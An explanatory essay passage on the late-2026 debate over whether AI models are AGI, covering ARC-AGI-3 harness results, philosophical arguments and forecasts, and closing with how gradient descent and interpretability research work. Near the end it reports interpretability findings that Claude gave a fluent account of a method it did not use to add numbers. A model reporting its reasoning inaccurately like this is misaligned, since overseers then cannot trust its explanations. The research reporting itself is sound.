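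The argument for crediting the whole system is that a harness can contain a great deal of human ingenuity. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent in the official test. Part of the gain may come from second attempts, since the team reran games on which the model scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

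Schema gives the model a method for investigating a game, whereas OpenAI's adapter only gives it a better memory. With the adapter, Astra still had to work out the rules and plan its moves, so that score is good evidence that its weights support fast learning. The 62.7 per cent score shows how well Astra performs when it has to decide what to write down. A buyer whose software lacks the memory features should expect a result closer to that.

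The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an external technique for prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The paper originally ruled out harnesses for official scores, but since Astra's release, ARC Prize has decided to publish results both with and without them, clearly labeled.

### What the scores mean for the claim about novelty

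Sceptics have long argued that language models can only recombine their training data. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued for a moderate version of this view. It said that reasoning models could adapt to some extent, but that they depended on training in the relevant field and had little success in unfamiliar fields. ARC Prize also expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person.

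Astra disproved that prediction within six months. The run in which it scored 98.6 per cent overall beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. The comparison may even have favoured people slightly, because they played about nine games in a session and could apply lessons from earlier games, whereas the standard harness keeps a model's notes only for the current game.

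Astra also built its own tools when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize tested this in a separate harness, and the human players had no such tools, so the results cannot be fairly compared with theirs. The test does show Astra extending its account of a game as new rules appeared.

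The strong claim that language models cannot handle novelty can therefore no longer be defended. A weaker objection is that Astra may have practised on similar games, as earlier models probably did with ARC puzzles. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the games different from one another, and rejected pairs of games if a single program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs. This makes memorised solutions useless, but practice could still teach good habits, such as trying each control once and recording the effect. Those habits would be a real skill at exploring unfamiliar games, though the scores don't measure how well they would carry over to an unfamiliar office or laboratory.

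### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, but the games test only a small part of them. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore test a guess with a single move.

Few of these conditions hold in ordinary work. A manager who changes a product's price may not know for months whether it was a good decision, and customers may react differently the next time. People may also disagree about what counts as success. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has made meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it warned when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

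ARC Prize openly says its target moves, because each test is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. Critics can complain that this changes the target whenever a model reaches it. Chollet's proposed end point is when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it cannot confirm that none remain, since someone may always think of another task. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

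### Learning that lasts

Playing a game does not change Astra's weights. Anything it learns while playing is in-context learning, which is lost when the session ends unless software saves it. ARC Prize describes carrying knowledge from one level to the next as "continual learning", but the term usually refers to learning that accumulates over much longer periods. A critic can accept every score in the table and still object that the model has learned nothing permanent. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test reflects the same limitation.

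Developers can compensate for some of this with files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on limited hardware without internet access. The system tests ideas about a game with short series of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. These files remain available when the prompt fills up and the model has to start a new one. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. OpenAI has added a similar feature to its coding agent, Codex, which lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job.

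Saved files can preserve facts and procedures, but it is less clear that they can replace the skill a person gains from practice. Someone who has played a hundred puzzle games tends to notice a promising move without consulting notes, whereas the model has to find the right file and read it again. Huxiu reported that Astra failed to reuse notation it had invented, which suggests that useful discoveries can still be lost. A direct test would give a system a long series of unfamiliar games over several weeks and check whether it needed fewer actions as it went on. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show this kind of improvement because it scores each game separately.

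A system that changes its weights during use may still not retain what it learns. The winning teams in ARC Prize's 2024 and 2025 competitions trained their models further during the test. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, does all its training at that stage, starting from random values and learning from a single puzzle. It solved 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 test set this way. But each trained network is used for only one puzzle, so what it learns is as temporary as what a model learns from a prompt.

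Lasting changes to a model's weights more often come from its developer. Frieder's system records its own runs for later training, and one of the selected entries in each competition track used weights that had been adjusted by reinforcement learning. Experience can therefore improve a later version of a model, but only after someone has chosen the records and trained on them. If a user corrects a model's mistake, a model with the same weights can repeat it later unless the harness has saved the correction and puts it back in the prompt.

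## The argument over whether current models are already AGI

People have argued since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, that language models are AGI or close to it. That month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published their tests of an early version as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They worried that the answers to standard benchmarks might be in the training data, so they made up their own tasks, including drawing a unicorn by writing code for a diagram and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 managed both of these, and *Sparks* concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early but still incomplete version of AGI.

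"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, argued that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete form of AGI. It also reported that the model planned badly and could not learn from experience. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests exactly, because OpenAI had trained the model more before releasing it. Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further and wrote that AGI had already arrived.

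### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a more systematic case. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. The four of them work in philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, and their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires enough breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in those fields).
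3. People infer that others have it from their conversation and problem-solving, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models do at least as well as people whom everyone credits with general intelligence.

The second step excludes four common requirements, according to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California. Chen and colleagues do not demand perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person achieves, and they do not demand a human-like way of thinking or abilities beyond those of people.

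For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues consider the first two tiers met and the third unnecessary. They don't treat any single test as decisive, but they think general intelligence best explains all the results together.

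Much of the argument depends on comparing the model with an individual. Imagine a list of 100 cognitive tasks, 50 of which nearly every adult can do, with each adult also able to do 10 of the others. A model that can do 40 of the common tasks and 45 of the others can do 85 in total, compared with 60 for a person. It can do more of the tasks than any individual, but it fails at ten that almost everyone can do. Chen and colleagues could call this model generally intelligent because they do not require a human pattern of strengths, but someone who defines AGI by the tasks that people typically do could not.

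### Objections about goals, bodies and learning

Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not set their own goals, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user starts a task. But they argue that an Oracle of Delphi that answered correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds this argument hasty, because general intelligence may well include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. DeepMind's grid rates autonomy separately, which avoids this dispute.

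Critics also argue that a general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. Conner responds that a body matters because it provides feedback from the world. This objection applies more strongly to a chatbot than to an agent that runs programs and sees the results. Daniel Story, another commenter, finds Chen and colleagues' position inconsistent. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so leaving them out changes the definition.

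Language models need far more examples than children do, and Chen and colleagues' answer to this objection is more vulnerable. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill. The argument conflicts with his definition, under which the slower learner is less intelligent.

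The "stochastic parrot" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail at anything new. Some critics express this as a limit to interpolation, meaning that a model can fill gaps between training examples but not go beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replies that this distinction breaks down when each example has a great many features. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each described by 10,000 independent numbers. For any one number, a new example has a 999/1001 chance of lying between the lowest and highest training values. The chance that it does so for all 10,000 is:

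(999/1001)^10,000 ≈ 0.000000002

By this standard, almost every new input requires extrapolation. The effect is weaker for real text because its features are far from independent, but calling a model an interpolator still does not show which tasks it will fail.

### What behaviour can show

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the third step. In principle, a huge look-up table could store a good reply to every possible typed conversation. It would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot define intelligence.

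Such a table could never exist. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect his point, which is about concepts. He is right that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence is the best explanation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and a table that cannot exist is not a competing explanation.

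Maudlin also argues that how much a behaviour proves depends on what else is known about whoever produced it, and this point is harder to answer. Suppose people who have an ability pass an exam 90 per cent of the time and people who lack it pass 1 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person has the ability by 90. Suppose models with the ability also pass 90 per cent of the time, but models without it pass 45 per cent of the time because their training data contained similar questions. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 2. The same exam therefore does not give equally good evidence about people and models. Tasks that are new to both reduce the difference, because neither could have memorised the answers.

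Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind* that engineers already know how the models work, so nobody needs to infer intelligence to explain their behaviour.

### The reply that approximation is not intelligence

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse increasingly good statistical approximation with intelligence. Some of their premises are conceptual, so no new result could overturn them. Others are factual claims about what models could do in early 2026.

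Definitions of AGI based on performing human tasks are not new, although Chen and colleagues' version is lenient. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to work that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he defines AGI by the kinds of thinking most people can do. This history complicates the claim that AGI has always meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that recent writers weakened the term, partly for commercial reasons.

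Their other conceptual premise is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly about people. The example is sound, but it supports further testing more than giving up on behavioural evidence. Researchers find the limits of a pigeon's skill by giving it different tasks, and they can do the same with a model. A different process also doesn't show that a model lacks generality, unless general intelligence requires the human process, which Chen and colleagues deny.

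Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer evidence that the difference has consequences. In one study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the prompt said that the evidence was uncertain. This bears on Chen and colleagues' defence of hallucinations, that people also have false memories. A person who makes mistakes but knows when to doubt an answer is easier to rely on than a model with the same error rate that sounds equally sure of everything.

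### Which factual premises survived 2026

The critics' claim about mathematics no longer holds. By the start of the year, language models had solved a few of the problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that some of these had remained open because they were obscure, and that the models had mostly searched through and recombined known techniques.

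In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). Both problems were well known, so obscurity doesn't explain why they had stayed open. The first solution is a fast method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps in this method does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof-checking program Lean verified the disproof.

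The point about recombination is harder to assess. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), outside experts who examined *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted it but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. The AI may therefore have relied considerably on combining existing ideas. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and if recombination can solve problems that defeated experts, it does not limit mathematical depth much.

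The other factual premises have fared differently:

- **Dependence on people.** The critics wrote that models rely heavily on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. The results included solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. People still chose the problems, but the model needed little guidance once it had one.
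- **Long tasks.** GPT-6 Astra can work for days, so the claim that models struggle with long tasks now applies mainly to reliability.
- **Goals.** The critics wrote that models lack persistent goals. Chen and colleagues accept a similar premise and deny that it matters, so the proofs make no difference to it.
- **Fragility.** The critics cite medical tests in which models answered correctly even with key inputs missing, a sign of shortcuts, and became unstable after small changes to the questions. Those tests date from 2025. They are weak evidence about current models, but the mathematical proofs do not answer them.
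- **Economic effects.** The critics cite an estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The ten years have barely begun, and this figure depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what it can do.

The proofs show great depth in a field where a computer can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence of breadth. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That test predates GPT-6 Astra, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. It is therefore still plausible that AI is unreliable on open-ended work, but false that it can solve only minor mathematical problems.

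### Which system the evidence describes

Neither the model that attempted the 4,000 problems nor the one that generated OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof was for sale. In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster a quantum computer can be than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company used its own research system with a non-public Anthropic model.

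These results could meet the top tier of Chen and colleagues' evidence, at least in mathematics, but they do not show that the models people can buy would meet it. The evidence for Astra's own mathematical depth includes its FrontierMath score. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, another model's theorems and a third model's programming together show what the industry can do, not what any one system can do.

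A contributor to Leiter Reports argues that companies have trained people to treat "an LLM" as a single being, when there is only a mass of electrical activity with no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between different users' conversations. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 have different weights and behave differently in tests, which is enough to tell them apart. The boundary between a model and its harness is less clear, so a claim about AGI should state which harness the system used.

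### Whether people are general

Chen and colleagues mention the view that even people lack general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, defend that view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people reason in a circle when they define "general" by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of generality.

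Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is excellent compared with other people but poor compared with an ordinary chess program, which is not especially hard to write. They infer that people in general are bad at chess and don't notice because they compare themselves only with one another. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. Some animals are far better at echolocation than people are.

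Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these. The limits appear quickly, even in small problems. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A rule that turns those inputs into one yes-or-no answer can give either answer to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, about 10³⁰⁸. A person can easily learn a rule with a short description, such as "say yes if most of the inputs are yes". But most of the rules have no short description, and using one would mean memorising 1,024 separate answers, or more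 than a billion if there were 30 inputs.

This shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis can accept, but not that calling them "general" is meaningless. Few people need a patternless rule, and a doctor can be a general practitioner without being able to perform every operation. People are far more general than Deep Blue in the ordinary sense of the word.

The argument that people are not truly general also does not refute Chen and colleagues' comparison, because a language model could still be as general as people are. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the comparison and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to beat people at any important task they do and also fill gaps in human ability, though someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

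### Generality relative to a range of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, expresses this dependence formally. A claim that a system A is AGI has to specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that says how often each task comes up, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B for resources such as time, memory and outside tools. The system's generality is then its average performance:

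G = average of Π(task, A; B) over tasks drawn from μ

On this account, someone who calls a model AGI without specifying these things has said something undefined, which is different from saying something false.

Whether a model counts as AGI can depend on the choice of μ, the distribution of tasks it is judged on. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 per cent of tasks with checkable results and 40 per cent of open-ended ones. Its average is 89.5 per cent if nine tasks in ten are checkable, as a mathematician's might be, but 56.5 per cent if only three in ten are, as a manager's might be. The two could therefore disagree about whether the model is AGI even if both are right about its abilities.

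Majumdar also claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If the test is a simple pass mark on average success, this can happen only to systems near the threshold. If the pass mark is 95 per cent and a model scores exactly that, moving 1 per cent of the probability to tasks it always fails lowers its average to 94.05 per cent. A model that started at 98 per cent would still pass. In practice, the larger risk is that the tasks people give a model differ greatly from those in the benchmarks.

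A third result is that no computer program could correctly decide for every system whether it is AGI. Testers can still estimate how well a particular system performs on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, as developers do with a spam filter.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," which Axios used as its headline (Fried, 2026). He was more cautious when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later date its arrival to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He was more direct in an interview with Ben Thompson, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the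 chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men's companies stand to gain if people believe this.

The AGI Society found that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. One test, from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and treats success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited it in his response to Huang.

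Two Australian specialists gave different reasons for doubt in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that no definition of AGI is stable enough to support the claim. She asks which humans a model must outperform, at what, and with what tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

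Siegler draws a similar conclusion from Brockman's remarks. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* gives a less cynical explanation for the confusion. It describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so current models can have it in one sense but not in another.

### Forecasts and their definitions

People who still regard AGI as a future event disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

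On 25 November 2026, Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50 per cent, with a provisional figure of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The forecast implies that he thinks current models do not yet qualify, despite their superhuman results in some fields.

Legg also proposes a way to settle the question. A system would first have to pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to it would then search for weaknesses, and it would qualify if they found none after months of trying. Unlike Chollet's end point for the ARC-AGI tests, Legg's procedure gives the search for weaknesses a natural end, but neither can confirm that none remain.

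*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two other forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. LEAP's strict definition probably explains part of the 23-year difference, but the forecasters are also different people, and the panel answered in the spring, before Astra's release.

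### Classification and effects on society

Many people care about these dates because they expect AGI to transform society soon after it arrives. Kapoor and colleagues dispute that connection. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. If AI found promising new drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found a safe way to shorten them.

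If they are right, slow economic growth is poor evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, which weakens one of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's arguments. A declaration of AGI would also give little information about how soon hospitals or offices will change. A system could have large effects without meeting any definition of AGI, if it did a few important jobs well and organisations were ready to use it.

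### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest models available in late 2026. "Not shown" means the evidence is too incomplete to decide either way.

| Definition | Verdict | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: able to take on information tasks that someone can describe in language | AGI since 2023 | Breadth is enough without expert performance |
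| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable with an individual person's | AGI | Behaviour is good evidence, and gaps in ordinary abilities do not disqualify a system |
| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus: robust, flexible competence in new situations | Not AGI | Success on tests does not establish reliability elsewhere |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI: at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Not shown; Emerging AGI is the best-supported level | Testers lack human results for most tasks |
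| Hendrycks and colleagues: the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not AGI | Lasting memory is one of the ten required abilities |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Nobody has agreed which work to count or how to measure it |
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not AGI | The games test only a small part of what people can learn |
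| Legg's minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Not yet | Failure at ordinary tasks counts, however strong the model is elsewhere |
| Hassabis: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Not yet | Excellence in some fields does not make up for gaps in others |
| LEAP: better than the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at limited cost | Not AGI | The standard is expert performance across nearly all such work |
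| Goldfeder and colleagues: "general" in the literal sense | Not general, and neither are people | Every real system handles only a tiny share of possible tasks |
| Majumdar: generality relative to stated tasks, performance measure and resources | Undefined until someone states them | There is no generality independent of the choice of tasks |

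## What engineers specify and what training determines

Most judgments about whether a model is AGI depend on what it can do rather than how it acquired those abilities. Many researchers say that language models acquire them by being grown rather than built. That is partly right, but developers make many decisions before and during training, and the description doesn't show where those decisions end.

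### What people decide

| Decision | Example | What it leaves to training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | how many layers and attention heads the network has | which head does which job |
| Data | which web pages to keep and how often to repeat them | which facts and patterns the weights retain |
| Loss | −log p for the next token | the procedures that lower it |
| Optimiser | how far to move the weights at each step | where the weights end up |
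| Reward | credit for a program that passes its tests | how the model gets a program to pass |
| Behaviour guidelines | a document on when to refuse a request | how the model responds to requests that nobody foresaw |

The optimiser is the algorithm that uses the loss to change the weights. Engineers put a lot of work into the data, reward and guidelines. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's researchers build methods, environments and datasets to train its model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest. They also try to work out an ideal persona for it.

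Nobody writes the weights by hand. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, so someone who typed one every second would need about 5,500 years, and would not know which numbers to type. Nobody writes the procedures that the weights carry out, either. For example, researchers discovered the copying units called induction heads by studying networks that already contained them.

### One step of gradient descent

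Gradient descent changes each weight w by a simple rule:

new w = w − η × (dL/dw)

L is the loss, and the slope dL/dw measures how much the loss would change if w rose slightly. The learning rate, η, is a small number the developer chooses. If raising w would lower the loss, the slope is negative, so the rule raises w.

A network with one weight is enough to show a full step. Suppose the text so far is "The Earth revolves around the" and only two tokens can follow, "sun" and "moon". The network multiplies an input signal x by its weight and converts the result into a probability:

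p(sun) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w × x))

If w is 0.5 and x is 2, the probability of "sun" is 0.731 and the loss, −log p, is 0.313. For this network the slope works out as −(1 − p) × x, which is −0.538. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−0.538) = 0.554

The probability of "sun" rises to 0.752 and the loss falls to 0.285. The slope shrinks as p approaches 1, so the weight hardly changes when the prediction is already good.

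In a real network, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the loss and works back through the layers to find the slope for every weight. The optimiser averages these slopes over many passages before each step and usually adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

In the example, a person chose the sentence, the loss and the learning rate, but nobody chose the value 0.554. In a large network, nobody chooses what each weight does either. A weight's slope depends on the current values of the other weights, so its eventual role depends on everything that happened earlier in training.

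### Where the phrase came from

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped start mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its output. Buteau's *Lessons from Chris Olah* summarises a comparison Olah made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in which the architecture is a scaffold that people design and the training objective guides which circuits grow on it. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together do some job.

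Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Olah. A gardener can choose the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant. For AI, Amodei lists the equivalent choices as the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He omits rewards and behaviour guidelines, which give developers more control over the result than a trellis gives a gardener.

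Josh Batson, another Anthropic researcher, also describes models as grown rather than built, according to TechSpot's paraphrase of an MIT Technology Review article. Amodei uses the idea to argue for more research into how models work, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use it to warn that developers may lose control of what they make. *We don't craft AI, we grow it* (Bhattacharya, 2025) collects remarks from their podcast interviews that year. Yudkowsky says that people craft the technology that then grows the AI. Soares compares the process to "growing an organism" and complains that developers "don't get what they trained for".

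The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has used the metaphor himself. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he likes that "grown" still gives people a part in the process, since they grow crops on purpose. But he thinks the metaphor does not convey what people fail to understand about a model, or why. People who use it may mean that nobody wrote the model's behaviour, predicted it or chose it, or that nobody can easily read how the model works. These claims are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

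### Whether anyone wrote the behaviour

Nobody wrote the weights or the procedures they carry out, and no serious critic disputes this. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, states that models learn their own strategies during training and that these arrive "inscrutable to us". Developers do write much else, including the harness and many of the post-training examples. But an example only demonstrates the desired behaviour, and gradient descent must still find weights that produce it.

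Vannacci objects that language models are "designed and built". The principle they work on, statistical optimisation of token prediction, is public knowledge. Vannacci accepts that a model's complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output, but denies that this makes the model a mysterious black box.

Much of this is right. Anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication and addition that led to an output. Trott agrees that engineers know the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the arithmetic that turns a prompt into a prediction, and adds that a company's staff know these details even when the company keeps them secret. Some researchers think this is enough. One reviewer criticised a paper of Trott's, saying the field already more or less knew how transformers work.

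A model could predict tokens using many different procedures. For example, a network could lower its loss on sums by storing the answers, by carrying digits as schoolchildren do, or by some method that schools don't teach. If all three gave the same probabilities, they would have the same loss. Knowing that a model predicts tokens is therefore not enough to determine which procedure it uses, and the procedures will differ in where they fail.

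In Trott's analogy, engineers train a contraption of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They know what they trained it to do and can inspect every cog, but they still have to find out which cogs steer it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether people can interpret a model, because everyone knows the usual method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

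Individual neurons in a network often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The team therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They could then follow which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They found two paths running in parallel:

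- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 activate one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The rough path can be off by a few units because the other path supplies the exact last digit.

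The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, while gradient descent separately produced the parts that do the adding. A model can therefore give a fluent explanation of a correct method that it did not use.

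The addition-table feature also turned up in places that do not look like sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the founding date and the volume number (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the team swapped the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This kind of intervention is better evidence than the traced paths alone, because the team ran it on the original model and not on the replacement model.

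*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that other models split addition in a similar way, with some layers approximating the size of the answer and others working out properties such as whether it is odd or even. The result for 36 + 59 is therefore probably not specific to one Anthropic model.

Most of what a model does is harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples cover only a small part of what happens inside the model. The method also copies the pattern of which tokens attend to which from the original model, without explaining it.

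### The state of interpretability in late 2026

In 2025 Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for models. He set Anthropic a goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he was willing to bet that a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool would exist within five to ten years.

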